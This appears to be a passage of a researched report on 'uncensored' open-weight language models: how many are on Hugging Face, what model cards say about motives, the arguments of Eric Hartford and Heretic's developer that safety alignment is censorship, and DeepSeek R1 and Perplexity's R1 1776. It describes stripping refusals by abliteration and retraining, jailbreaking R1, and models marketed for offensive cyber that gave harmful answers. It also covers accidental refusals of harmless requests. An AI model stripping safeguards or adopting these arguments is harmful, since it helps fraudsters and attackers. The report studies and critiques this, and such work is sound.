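Lin and colleagues' total is larger than Sokhansanj's, although they collected their data two months earlier. This is partly because they defined "uncensored" broadly and partly because they also searched for words such as "NSFW" and "lewd" and the names of 41 mainstream models. The broad definition affects the download figures even more. The ten most downloaded models on their list account for about 47% of all downloads in the study, and seven of those ten are Mistral AI releases or members of the gpt-neo and gpt-j families. The 47% figure therefore doesn't measure concentration among people who remove refusals, because most of the ten models come from companies and research groups that never did so.

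The July 2026 total is harder to explain, since it comes four months after the 10a Labs data and is about half the size. 10a Labs found that 879 to 1,077 uncensored models were appearing each month in early 2026, so the number should have grown by several thousand. The most likely explanation is the counting method. Uploaders choose whether to add a tag, so a tag count leaves out repositories that mention abliteration only in the name or card. Deletions such as Triangle104's also lower a count of what is on the hub at one moment, while 10a Labs' dataset keeps what it had already collected. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* gives a similar number, over 6,000 abliterated models compared with about 600 in 2024.

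The catalogue lists just over 15,000 models, fewer than the roughly 17,600 to 18,800 that the 10a Labs total would have reached after six more months of uploads at the early 2026 rate. But 10a Labs describes that rate as a peak, so uploads may have slowed since, and the catalogue concentrates on abliterated models, so it may leave out some made by other methods. Its number of authors is more surprising, because it lists about 4.2 models per author, while 10a Labs found about 6.7 per account (12,182 models divided by the roughly 1,800 accounts in its two groups). The catalogue may be better at finding small accounts, or many small accounts may have appeared since March. Either would mean that the 10a Labs shares overstate how concentrated uploading is now. But the catalogue's operators don't publish the largest accounts' shares on the page where they give these totals, and the total is their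 own claim.

These totals include many compressed versions of other models, so they don't show how many times somebody has removed a model's refusals. Lin and colleagues classed 74.5% of their models as compressed versions, and 10a Labs classed about two-thirds of its repositories that way. The best available number is 10a Labs's count of 3,471 originals since January 2024.

### The rest of Hugging Face

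Uncensored models are a tiny part of the hub. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of what makes models popular, counted 2,669,509 public model repositories on 28 February 2026, within days of the end of the 10a Labs data. The 12,182 model repositories in the firm's data are less than half of one percent of that total. All the models in Sokhansanj's dataset together had 43.1 million downloads, slightly more than the 38.4 million for a single ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

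Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence on concentration across the hub in *Economies of Open Intelligence*. They analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models using internal records from Hugging Face, where several of them work. These records count at most one download of a model per user per day. The paper gives the shares of the ten largest developers, which can be added up for comparison with uncensored models.

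| Share of downloads | Uncensored models | Whole hub, June 2020 to August 2025 | Whole hub, models created August 2024 to August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5 accounts | 60.6% | 26.5% | 39.6% |
| Top 10 accounts | 76.8% | 41.5% | 53.4% |

Uncensored models are clearly more concentrated than the hub as a whole, but some of the difference comes from what each study covers and how it counts. Longpre and colleagues ignored downloads made more than a year after a model's release, to avoid crediting old models that automated software keeps downloading. Sokhansanj counted those downloads, so accounts that were popular in 2023 keep their advantage. The hub as a whole also includes image generators, speech recognisers and many other kinds of model, each with its own leading developers, so the biggest accounts in any one category tend to have a smaller share of the total.

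Another single category would be a fairer comparison. *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains* (2024) gives figures for text classifiers, programs that sort text into groups such as spam and not spam. Of 45,588 such models on the hub, the 20 most popular received 86.1% of a month's downloads, so the 20 largest accounts must have received at least that share. The top 20 accounts for uncensored models received 85.8%. This comparison is also imperfect, because the classifier figure covers one month and the uncensored figure covers several years, but it suggests that extreme concentration in downloads is normal for a category on Hugging Face.

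How concentrated the hub looks also depends partly on who gets credit for each download. In another analysis, Longpre and colleagues credited each download of an adapted model to the developer of the model it was made from. Counted this way, developers outside the top 20 account for more than half of all downloads. The revised version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* explains that the rule traces each model back to one with no known parent. For uncensored models, it would credit Meta, Alibaba and the other companies whose models were the starting point, rather than mradermacher or huihui-ai.

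Repackagers are also prominent across the whole hub. Among recent models, lmstudio-community is the largest developer by downloads, with 16.4%, and it mostly converts other developers' models. mlx-community, the fourth-largest redistributor of uncensored models, has 2.6% of downloads across the hub. Longpre and colleagues connect the rise of these intermediaries with the growing size of models, which makes conversion more necessary for people with ordinary computers. The same need would put a team like mradermacher near the top of the uncensored category even if its members didn't care whether a model refuses.

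## What a model card can tell us about motive

Upload counts don't explain why people remove refusals. The creators' own words are better evidence, and the model card is the obvious place to look for them. A stated motive is a reason for making or publishing a model that its creator gives in a card, essay or interview. Cards also contain other kinds of statement that are easy to mistake for one:

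- A suggested use tells readers what the model may be good for, such as role-play or medical questions. A creator may expect a use without having made the model for it.
- A liability disclaimer makes the user responsible for what happens. People can attach the same disclaimer whatever led them to make the model.
- A technical description explains what the creator changed. Weidmann told Stokel-Walker that Heretic "turns a model into an answering machine", which describes the effect and leaves out the reason for wanting it.
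- An advertisement gives people grounds for downloading the model. An account called Audnai, for example, claims that one of its models refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests.

A statement in a model card generally counts as a motive if it explains why the creator chose to make the model. "I write horror fiction and the original kept refusing" would count, but "Suitable for horror fiction" only describes a use. Creators have little reason to mention some motives, so readers may have to infer them. For example, an advertisement may suggest that its creator wants customers or a reputation.

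### One card, sentence by sentence

The card for WizardLM-13B-Uncensored, one of Eric Hartford's 2023 models, is on an account called QuixiAI. Only one of the card's seven sentences gives a reason for making the model.

Hartford begins with a technical description, saying that he trained WizardLM on part of its original data after removing responses that contained "alignment / moralizing". The word "moralizing" shows that he disliked those responses, but careful readers could disagree about whether one disapproving word amounts to a motive.

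In the model card, Hartford says he aims to make a WizardLM with no alignment built in, "so that alignment (of any sort) can be added separately". As an example, he mentions a small add-on file of weight changes, trained on people's judgements of the model's answers. This stated motive is narrow. Hartford does not explain why alignment is better added later than built in, or who should choose it. A company that wanted stricter rules than WizardLM's developers had chosen could share this aim, and so could someone who wanted no rules at all. His statement does not show that he opposes safety training, because he expects some users to put alignment back. However, he publishes the model without any, and nobody has to add it.

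In the third sentence, Hartford thanks the open-source AI community and the people who helped him. The other four are a disclaimer, in which he warns that the model has no guardrails and that users are responsible for what they do with it, as they would be with a knife, gun, lighter or car. He adds that publishing the model's output is the same as publishing one's own words, and that nobody can blame the model for the result.

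The knife comparison answers an objection to publishing the model by implying that makers of dangerous tools do nothing wrong when they supply them to adults. It doesn't establish a motive, because a person can answer an objection and still have a different reason for acting, as people who sell knives usually do. A novelist, a security tester and a fraudster could all attach the same four sentences to a model.

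Similar warnings also appear on models that do refuse. When Lin and colleagues checked their classifier's mistakes, they found it had labelled many ordinary models uncensored because their cards contained disclaimers. One was Llama-3.2-1B, which Meta had trained for safety.

### Copied, automatic and missing text

The same seven sentences appear word for word on another account, Tommy1wheeelr, in the card for a larger model, WizardLM-30B-Uncensored. They include the thanks to everyone "who helped me out", where "me" is presumably still Hartford. Nobody seems to have tidied the page, which has two tables that list the same test scores but give averages of 52.32 and 56.46, because one includes a test that the other leaves out. A researcher who counted cards would find two people who want alignment to be separate from the model, but the evidence supports only one.

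Researchers who study model cards for other purposes have faced the same problem. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) required original text and started from the 1,000 top models on Hugging Face. It found that cards for adapted, merged and quantized models often extend the card of the model they came from, so it excluded all such cards, which left 176.

Copying could distort a count of uncensored models' cards even more. At 10a Labs' average of 2.4 copies per original, a reason given in one card could appear in as many as 3.4 repositories, or about ten for huihui-ai's models. These are upper limits, because some redistributors write their own text. Others, such as mradermacher, are semi-automated and publish too many cards to write by hand. Text from a template reflects the views of whoever wrote the template, who may never have looked at the model. Even the tags at the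 top of a card may not be anyone's choice, because many software libraries add them during upload, according to Hugging Face's guide for uploaders, *Model Cards*.

Counting each producer once would solve most of this, but many may not have given a reason. According to Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation*, uploaders can omit any part of a model card or not write one. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reports that 67.04% of all models on the hub have a card, and that the median card has about 238 words and the shortest has 11 characters. Hugging Face recommends that a card cover the model's intended uses and limits, its training and its test results, but doesn't ask uploaders why they made the model.

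Nobody has published the same figures for uncensored models alone, but there are signs that many of their cards say little. 10a Labs could not tell from the metadata how producers had made 21% of the originals, and producers who don't explain their method are unlikely to explain their motive. Lin and colleagues had to infer that one model was uncensored from the name of its training data, because its creator had not said what the model was for or whether it had safeguards.

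The reasons given in model cards probably over-represent people with a cause. Someone who thinks refusals are wrong in principle has more to say about why they made a model than someone who ran a free program one evening to see what would happen.

### Uses declared in cards

Lin and colleagues have come closest to coding the cards of uncensored models, though their analysis covers uses rather than motives. They collected 1,167 tags that uploaders had attached to the 11,598 models in their study and picked out 61 that described what a model could do. They sorted these into ten categories and searched every model's metadata for them. The method found at least one use for 96.84% of the models, and some models appear in several categories. It was right for 93 of the 100 models that the researchers checked by hand.

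| Declared use | Models |
|---|---|
| General uncensored content | 5,056 |
| Sexual or other "not safe for work" (NSFW) role-play | 3,446 |
| Sexual content | 2,411 |
| NSFW storytelling | 2,369 |
| Violent content | 832 |
| Unrestricted coding | 807 |
| Offensive cybersecurity | 413 |
| Medical advice and anatomy | 390 |
| Hateful and insulting speech | 238 |
| Self-harm and mental health | 237 |

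The largest category shows only that the models are uncensored. The others suggest that uploaders mention sex and fiction far more often than hacking, too wide a gap for a 7% error rate to explain. They don't show that most creators wanted to write erotica, because about three-quarters of the models are compressed copies, whose tags may come from somebody else's card, and one popular role-play model can add dozens of entries to its category. A tag may also be a warning. Lin and colleagues call all ten categories "malicious functionalities", but that is a judgement about the models and doesn't establish what a person who tagged one for medical advice intended.

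### How Hugging Face's rules affect the wording

Uploaders also choose their words with the platform's rules in mind. Stokel-Walker reports that Hugging Face prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code. Uploaders must take steps beforehand to reduce the risk that a model could produce child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, an archived copy of the rules from August 2026. Hugging Face may remove content and suspend or close accounts.

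It is debatable whether removing refusals breaks these rules. Lin and colleagues treat publishing uncensored models as a violation. The strongest support for their view is the duty to reduce risk, since refusals help stop a model from producing abuse material. In their tests, uncensored models answered 66.19% of the requests about child abuse, compared with 20.71% for the other models. But the rule about cyberattacks covers models *designed* for them, and a producer who removes all refusals may have had no particular request in mind. Hugging Face has left thousands of these models in place.

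If a rule depends on what a model is designed for, the model card is important evidence, because uploaders describe the model's purpose there. A producer who wants to help people break into computers therefore has a reason to write "unrestricted" or "for research", the same words an honest researcher would use.

A few words may have affected which of Audnai's models stayed on Hugging Face. In early October 2026, the site took down a version of the open-weight model GLM-5.3 that Audnai had marketed as "abliterated for offensive cyber". When Stokel-Walker's article appeared in November, another abliterated GLM-5.3 from the same account was still available, though users had to accept conditions to get the files. Its name was the same but without the words "for offensive cyber". An "unrestricted" version of another model, Kimi K3.1, was also still available. Nobody has shown whether the two GLM-5.3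 repositories held the same weights.

Hugging Face left up other models with similar descriptions, so the phrase alone may not explain the removal. The creators of one described it as "built for offensive cybersecurity" and claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware. Hugging Face generally acts when users report a model, so a complaint may have prompted the removal. The company did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed that model and left the others. Whatever the reason, uploaders who noticed the removal had an incentive to choose milder words, which would make their cards less useful as evidence of purpose.

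Stokel-Walker's list of models marketed for attacks also includes one from huihui-ai with "CyberStrike-OffSec" in its name. Producers usually keep the name of the model they started from, so the phrase may come from an earlier developer. If so, we can learn from the name what huihui-ai chose to abliterate, but not what huihui-ai wanted people to do with it.

#### The "Not-For-All-Audiences" flag

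Hugging Face also has a "Not-For-All-Audiences" tag, which puts a warning in front of a model's page that readers can click through. In *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), the company described consent as a core value, including consent to what users see, and the tag serves that purpose. Uploaders can add it themselves, and staff sometimes ask them to, as no-mad, a Hugging Face employee, did on one repository in *Add the "Not-For-All-Audiences" Tag*.

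Lin and colleagues found the content-warning flag on 1,916 of their models, or 16.52%, and took it to mean that Hugging Face had identified those models as breaking its policy. But under Hugging Face's instructions, uploaders can add the flag without any finding against them, so the 16.52% does not measure violations. It is also a poor measure of adult content, because at least 1,530 of the 3,446 models tagged for NSFW role-play had no flag. Uploaders add the flag because they expect some adult content or because staff asked them to, and neither is a reason for making the model.

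### What users of a forum talk about

The best systematic evidence about attitudes comes from *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026), a study of r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit community for people who run open models on their own computers. The researchers collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023 to January 2025 and used software to group the posts by topic. From 23 relevant groups, they selected the posts with the most comments, leaving out those that were only about closed models or hardware.

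The paper gives inconsistent sample sizes. Its methods section reports 134 posts and 2,270 comments in one place and 124 posts and 14,813 comments in another, while the posts in its list of topics add up to 132. The researchers may have coded only 2,270 of the comments, but they do not explain the difference.

The researchers read 55 of the posts to find views about openness and reasons for using open models. One researcher assigned all the codes and discussed them with the rest of the team, so there is no measure of how often a second reader would have agreed. The codes across all themes add up to 1,257.

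| Theme | Codes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Open source | 314 | 25.0% |
| Tinkering | 284 | 22.6% |
| Cost | 144 | 11.5% |
| Privacy | 129 | 10.3% |
| Profit | 114 | 9.1% |
| Data | 66 | 5.3% |
| Role-play | 42 | 3.3% |
| Censorship | 34 | 2.7% |
| Six smaller themes | 130 | 10.3% |

Of the 34 codes about censorship, 26 are for the view that models shouldn't be censored and eight are for the view that uncensored models represent people more accurately. Opinion about role-play is more mixed. Of its 42 codes, 24 are for favorable opinions, nine for the view that sexual interest drives progress, seven for criticism, and two for neutral comments.

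These low shares do not show that censorship and role-play matter little to people who run open models, because Lee and colleagues chose posts to study openness. They selected one of the forum's 363 posts in a group about story-writing models. They put that post, along with the posts announcing WizardLM-13B-Uncensored and another uncensored model, in a separate set of 79 about how members develop projects together. They coded that set differently, recording things like requests for help and suggestions for the next version.

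The study is also a poor source for counting creators' motives, because most members of the forum probably use models without publishing any, and Lee and colleagues did not separate them from the members who do publish. A user's reason for wanting an uncensored model may differ from a producer's reason for making one, especially if the producer hopes to earn money from it. The data end about ten months before Heretic brought in hundreds of new producers.

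No published study appears to have coded the motives that creators state in the cards of uncensored models. 10a Labs lists the motivations of key actors among its subjects but gives no count of them. Researchers could take a random sample of its 1,055 producers, read each producer's cards once, set aside copied text and have two people code the rest. Creators have publicly given reasons such as user control, fiction, security research and income, but nobody yet knows how common each one is.

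## User control and the claim that alignment is censorship

Hartford's 2023 essay *Uncensored Models* is the fullest early defence of uncensored models. He wrote it because people kept asking how he had made his versions of WizardLM. He argues that people with different values should be able to have different models, that refusals get in the way of legitimate work, that owners should control the software on their own computers, and that anyone who wants to build a new alignment needs an unaligned model to start from. The argument about legitimate work mostly concerns fiction and role-play. The other three are political because they concern who decides what a model does. Weidmann, the developer of Heretic, later made a related argument about the power of AI companies. Stokel-Walker reports that he called safety alignment "censorship".

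### The ownership argument

Hartford puts this argument in one line: "It's *my* computer, it should do what I want." His toaster, car, lighter and knife all do what he wants, and he asks why a model on his own machine should decide whether to answer him. The argument has three premises:

1. The computer belongs to the user.
2. A tool should do what its owner wants.
3. A model that refuses a request overrules its owner.

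Users who own their computers don't own the models they run in the same way. Developers publish weights under licences, and some, such as Meta's Llama licence, forbid certain uses. Hartford could fairly answer that a licence is a legal matter and that he is writing about what users ought to be able to do.

The premise about tools is weaker. Many tools have limits that their owners never asked for, such as a toaster that stops after a few minutes or a car with a capped top speed. Few owners think of this as disobedience, and one who does can usually remove the limit. The comparison therefore supports a right to change one's own copy of a model, but it doesn't show that the developer was wrong to build in refusals, and Hartford doesn't claim that.

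Knives and toasters also supply no knowledge, whereas someone who asks a model for a phishing email gets the wording, which is a large part of the skill involved. Weidmann compared AI to a search engine instead. In an NPR report carried by the public broadcaster WXXI, he called criminal use "a corollary of what AI models are: namely, tools". A search engine is a closer match because it gives people information they lack, but it finds existing pages, while a model writes new text on request and can keep a conversation going.

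Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a Nebraska-based counterterrorism research consortium, told NPR that some abliterated models respond to talk of bomb-making with cheerful encouragement. He worried about the effect on someone with no other company. This is an expert's impression and doesn't show how often anyone acts on such encouragement. Flattery is also a separate fault from failing to refuse. In November 2026 Weidmann released a version of Heretic with options to reduce a model's excessive praise, according to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ araçlarındaki sansürü kaldıran Heretic'in geliştiricisi evinde ölü bulundu*, a Turkish news report.

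A refusal leaves the owner free to look elsewhere, so "overrules" is a strong word for it. Hartford's better point is that the owner didn't choose the refusals, and sometimes the model's creators hardly chose them either. WizardLM's creators trained it on ChatGPT's answers, so it also learned ChatGPT's refusals. In an example Hartford gives from the training data, the request describes a spy who wants to hide the message "MEET ME TONIGHT" in the last letters of five inspirational quotes. The recorded answer declines to help with "illegal or unethical activities, including espionage".

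The request is a harmless word puzzle, but it is impossible to solve because five last letters can't spell a thirteen-letter message. A useful answer would have pointed this out. It is very unlikely that anyone at Microsoft decided WizardLM should refuse word puzzles. The example is good evidence that some refusals are accidental, which is a reason to correct those refusals but doesn't by itself justify removing the others.

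### Harm to others and the step to publishing

Hartford ends his essay with the same warning he gives on his WizardLM model card, that users are responsible for what they do with the output. This assigns blame for any harm but leaves open whether more people will be harmed, and an owner's control over a tool normally stops where its use injures someone else.

The *Financial Times* tested altered models in May 2026 with Alice, an AI security company. According to The Insider's Russian-language summary of the *FT* report, the models gave the lethal dose of the poison ricin, wrote code for stealing credit card details and produced descriptions of child sexual abuse. Hartford argues that wanting to know how to build a bomb is completely different from building one, and that knowledge isn't illegal. This is a reasonable defence of the ricin answer, since most people who ask will do nothing with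 it, but a poor defence of the other two. Working code is a tool for theft, and in some countries merely possessing written descriptions of child sexual abuse is a crime.

In a later post, Hartford, in *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*, tried out objections on OpenAI's model, which he expected to be more civil than his human opponents. He asked GPT-4 for a rebuttal of his essay and then for a reply to the rebuttal. The five objections were:

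- criminals could misuse the models;
- extremist groups could use them to spread their ideas;
- a compliant answer may be inaccurate;
- AI can affect a whole society, and a toaster can't;
- a technical fix can't settle an ethical question.

Hartford wrote that both sides had merit but that his argument was stronger "and, of course, correct". The exchange is weak evidence for either side because GPT-4 wrote whichever case he requested, but it does show that an aligned model would write a defence of uncensored models.

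GPT-4's most useful reply is an analogy with cars, which people misuse but societies still allow, punishing drivers who break the rules. But drivers need licences, cars carry number plates and the police can watch the road, while a model on a home computer has no equivalent controls. The police can still investigate a crime committed with a model's help, as they do when a criminal has learned from a book. Punishing people afterwards works better for fraud, where a victim may complain, than for a bombing.

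Even if the ownership argument succeeds, it covers only a person's own copy. Hartford also published his models for strangers to download, and justifying that takes a further premise, for instance that each downloader is an owner with the same rights and that a producer may help them use those rights. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, gave the critics' view to Stokel-Walker, saying that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves but that offering altered models to everybody is a different matter. The producer also helps people who would never have managed to remove the safeguards, and can't tell who they are.

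That difference was large in 2023. Training one of Hartford's smaller models took about 26 hours on a machine rented from Microsoft. Three years later, *Financial Times* journalists used Heretic to alter a Llama model in under ten minutes. Dr. Web's *Heretic-Tool* reports that Kawin Ethayarajh, an AI researcher at the University of Chicago, told the newspaper that the average person can now do what once took an informed and persistent one. Each new uncensored upload therefore adds less to what people could do anyway. But this is only true because Weidmann published the tool, so the question of responsibility for what strangers do with uncensored models moves from the people who produce them to the toolmaker.

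### Many alignments or none

Hartford argues that there is no "one true correct alignment". The models he was writing about learned their alignment from ChatGPT, which in his view broadly follows American popular culture and law and leans progressive. He thinks Democrats, Republicans, Christians, Muslims and every other interest group deserve their own model. To build one, he says, they must start with an unaligned model that has been trained to follow instructions.

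The claim about ChatGPT fitted the amateur and academic models of early 2023. It fits less well now that Meta, Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek do their own safety training. But a few companies still choose the values of models used by people from different cultures.

Whether there is a correct alignment may depend on the subject. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, mapped the topics that several models refuse. They found that the models behaved similarly on illegal activities and very differently on politics. This suggests that developers broadly agree about help with weapons or trafficking, but not about subjects like parties and religions, which are Hartford's examples. However, models can also agree because their developers trained them on the same company's answers, as WizardLM's did, in which case they will share refusals that nobody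 independently thought right.

GPT-4's objection about extremist groups also applies to this premise, because "every demographic and interest group" includes people who want a model for recruiting terrorists. In the reply it wrote for Hartford, GPT-4 left such groups to the police. A pluralist could instead exclude them, but would then have to say who decides which groups to exclude, and Hartford wanted to take that decision away from OpenAI.

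The technical claim, that other alignments need an unaligned base, is too strong. A religious organisation could do without an unaligned model by retraining a model as Hartford did, but replacing the refusals in the training data with answers it approved of. Perplexity, an American AI search company, later took a similar route with R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. An unaligned model is convenient, though, because one person can remove the refusals and many groups can reuse the result.

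This argument is also in tension with the one about ownership. A model for a conservative religious community would presumably refuse requests for pornography, and might refuse more requests overall than ChatGPT does. Hartford's comparison of a model to a toaster implies a model that never refuses. The two positions are compatible if users choose what their models refuse, but a published model without refusals is ready to use only for people who want none, and models for people who want some refusals still have to be built.

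Users can add different refusals cheaply by writing a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives at the start of every conversation. *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026), a paper on the misuse of alignment methods, describes this as nearly free and easy to change, though superficial. So an unaligned model can support many alignments if people make the effort to add them. But the argument would be stronger if producers could point to communities that had added their own values to these models. Hartford names none in his essay, which he wrote within weeks of the idea taking hold.

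#### Hartford's concession about public chatbots

Hartford calls OpenAI's alignment "pretty good" for general purposes and says it is "unarguably a good thing" for popular public chatbots to resist dangerous and controversial questions. He adds that refusals protect the company that runs the service politically, legally and in the press. He therefore thinks that whoever offers a service to the public should add safeguards, but that the underlying model should have none.

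This position is coherent, and many software components work that way. Its weakness is that a producer can't control where a model ends up. Anyone can put an uncensored model behind a website without safeguards, and the model card's warning that users are responsible won't stop them. Hartford's later work for the paid service Venice.ai comes close to the case he had conceded, that of a popular public chatbot, although he may see a service for adults as different.

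### The argument from power

Weidmann told NPR, in a report carried by WXXI, that the companies were a "very small set of entities that decide what is acceptable" and that this created a stifling intellectual climate. He also warned that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, this "will lock in power structure forever". He was working on ways to keep Heretic available in case sites such as Hugging Face removed abliterated models.

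He went further in a farewell message on 28 November 2026, ending his work on Heretic. He died shortly afterwards. According to DonanımHaber, he argued that people will come to see the world through AI, so control over one's own model becomes a question of freedom of thought. Newsbomb's Greek report *«Η μάχη για την ελευθερία της σκέψης»* gives the same account and adds that he contrasted freedom of thought with mere freedom of expression.

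The argument is that a few companies set the limits of the most capable models, which people will depend on for what they know and think. Governments and companies can have versions without limits, and if the public can't, the imbalance will become permanent. Supporters of this argument conclude that unrestricted models must be available to everyone.

The first two steps have some support. Ball and Hackemann describe a market where a few firms, mostly American and Chinese, control the main models. They also cite a six-country survey in which the share of people using generative AI every week rose from 18% to 34% in a year. Weekly use at that level is far from dependence, but Weidmann was making a prediction. The third step is plausible too, since a company that trains a model can run a version without the refusals. Hunter says police may use altered models to simulate terrorist attacks.

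The last step of this argument is the weakest. Heretic can't modify the most capable commercial models, because their weights aren't public. The International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned, puts open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones, so uncensored copies give the public roughly the capabilities that the powerful had some months earlier. These copies also depend on the companies that Weidmann distrusted, because producers can only alter models that Meta, Google or Alibaba chooses to release. When American lawmakers attended a demonstration of abliterated models in April 2026, one of them, Andy Ogles, called it frightening. If such alarm leads developers or governments to stop the release of weights, the public will have less access to capable models than before.

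Critics also object that an unrestricted model can give one ordinary person more power over another, for example by helping a fraudster cheat a pensioner. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, complained to an audience in Barcelona that "frontier capability is available to anyone, regardless of intent". He sells protection against attacks, so he has an interest in the threat, but his point directly answers Weidmann's. Wide distribution weakens the companies' control but also helps criminals, and no one has measured which effect is larger.

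Sharing Weidmann's concern about concentrated power doesn't require accepting his remedy, either. Ball and Hackemann share it, and they recommend competition between developers, more transparency and independent tests of what models suppress. Weidmann might reply that all of these need the cooperation of governments and companies, whereas anybody can use Heretic today.

### Three things that people call censorship

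Calling alignment "censorship" groups together practices that differ in who wants them and why:

- **Omissions that a state requires.** China's rules oblige developers to uphold "Core Socialist Values", and chatbots there avoid subjects such as the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989.
- **Company policy on dangerous requests.** A developer decides that its model should not help with weapons, fraud or the abuse of children, sometimes because the law requires it.
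- **Refusals of harmless requests.** A model declines something that its developer probably never meant to forbid, as with the spy puzzle.

The ordinary meaning of censorship fits the state's omissions best. Ball and Hackemann quote a dictionary that defines it as a system in which an authority limits the ideas people may express and stops others from seeing them. A company that won't explain how to make a bomb limits its own product, and its customers can still read and write what they like elsewhere. Weidmann's idea of AI as a lens counters this argument, because access to other sources matters less if most people learn about the world through the same few models. Refusals of harmless requests are faults, and developers have a reason to fix them because such refusals annoy customers.

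Researchers also use "censorship" broadly. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, distinguish "global censorship", which nearly all models share, from "local censorship", which reflects the policies or ideology behind a particular model. Global censorship includes refusals about weapons, cyberattacks and abuse material. Neither term covers mistaken refusals, but the distinction makes it possible to test whether political omissions and safety refusals occur independently.

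### DeepSeek's R1 as a test case

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, in January 2025. People soon noticed that it avoided subjects sensitive to the Chinese government, even when they ran it on their own computers. Hartford's complaint applies especially well here, because the computer belongs to the user but a foreign government's rules determine the answer.

Naseh and colleagues built a set of 10,030 questions that R1 censors and other models answer. They drew up 96 sensitive topics with the help of an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet, then collected questions from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o. They discarded any question that at least one of three American models flagged as unsafe, and kept the rest only if R1 censored them.

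The filtering mattered because an existing set of 1,156 questions about Chinese politics was a poor test of political censorship. OpenAI's o3-mini also censored about 83% of them, and many were harmful requests with a Chinese setting, so the set would have measured safety refusals as well.

Only 2.7% of R1's censored answers were refusals. In the other 97.3%, R1 skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China. For example, when asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, it replied that Taiwan has always been part of China. A test that equates censorship with refusal would record almost all of these answers as compliance, and a method that only suppresses refusals might not change them. Commenters on Hacker News disagree about whether Heretic's default settings affect political censorship at all.

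R1 was much less strict about dangerous requests. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of how the model reasons, tested it on a standard set of harmful requests. R1 gave harmful answers to 58.8% of those about misinformation and to many about cybercrime and chemical and biological weapons. Google's much smaller Gemma 2 answered 3.6% of the weapons requests and refused everything else. DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports the same weakness. Its models rejected about 25% of requests when used with the company's separate risk-control system. Without that system, they rejected relatively few and gave more unsafe answers.

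Political omission and safety refusal are separate results of training, so a model can have a lot of one and little of the other. For example, it can follow a government's line closely and still help with dangerous requests.

### R1 1776, a narrower kind of uncensoring

Perplexity tried to remove only the political censorship from R1. In February 2025 it released an altered version called R1 1776, after the year of American independence. The hub page, Perplexity's *R1 1776*, describes removing "Chinese Communist Party censorship" and doesn't mention refusals of dangerous requests. The company's stated reason was practical. Its AI team, quoted in eWeek, said it couldn't make use of R1's reasoning without first dealing with the bias and censorship.

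According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, a newsletter article, human experts listed about 300 topics that China censors, and Perplexity collected 40,000 user prompts about them. It then trained R1 further on factual answers to those prompts and tested the new model on about 1,000 sensitive questions. People and AI models judged the answers. The table compares Perplexity's figures with those of Naseh and colleagues.

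| Model | Censored in Perplexity's test | Censored among Naseh and colleagues' 10,030 questions |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | About 85% | 100%, by selection |
| DeepSeek-V3 | About 73% | 13.4% |
| R1 1776 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About 5% | Not reported |
| QwQ-32B, from Alibaba | Not reported | 0.13% |

The two tests give very different figures for V3, the general-purpose DeepSeek model on which R1 is based. They used different questions, and Perplexity's judges also looked for evasive or overly sanitized answers, which may have led them to mark more answers as censored. A percentage of "censored" answers means little without the questions and the marking scheme. Still, both tests give R1 1776 the same score, and Naseh and colleagues had no stake in its success.

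R1 1776's accuracy is less certain. For 600 of their questions, Naseh and colleagues compared its answers with those they had obtained from the original R1 by a jailbreak. OpenAI's o3 rated R1's answer more accurate in 62.5% of cases, and GPT-4.1 did so in 58.17%. One R1 1776 answer described Qin Yongmin, a Chinese dissident, as a student leader in the 1989 protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a pro-democracy manifesto. GPT-4.1 marked both statements as false. In 69.83% of cases, GPT-4.1 also rated R1's answer closer to o3-mini's than R1 1776's was, but this shows bias only if o3-mini is neutral.

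These results show that a model can stop evading a subject without becoming reliable about it. They don't show that an ordinary user is better off with R1, since that user would normally get the stock answer and not the jailbroken one. Perplexity also decided what counted as a factual answer, and The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* notes that it didn't disclose where its answers came from. Users of R1 1776 got Perplexity's choices in place of DeepSeek's, which may well be an improvement but isn't the user control that Hartford wanted.

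#### What the quantized copy refused

Rager and colleagues tested a smaller, 70-billion-weight version of R1 1776. They prompted the model to list subjects it might avoid, had it write six requests about each, and counted a subject as refused if at least half of the requests failed. The model refused none of ten groups of China-sensitive topics at full precision, but refused all ten after they quantized it to eight bits per weight. Perplexity's paid service had been running a quantized version with the same problem, which the company fixed by 8 April 2025. Naseh and colleagues cite pages they visited later that month, so they probably tested the service after the fix.

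This finding matters for uncensored models in general, because most people run quantized copies. Naseh and colleagues found that the smaller model DeepSeek had derived from R1 censored only 0.15% of their questions, whereas Rager and colleagues found that it refused widely. Rager's team used subjects that the model had listed as forbidden, which may explain part of the gap. The gap is a reason for caution about how common the problem is.

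The same test gives some evidence on whether Perplexity removed only political censorship. The quantized copy still refused requests about weapons, human trafficking, fraud and cybercrime. It answered requests on a few non-political subjects that the DeepSeek version refused, such as drug use and academic dishonesty, so the change affected slightly more than political censorship. But quantization had brought back the political refusals and could have brought back some of the others, so the result for the full-precision model may differ.

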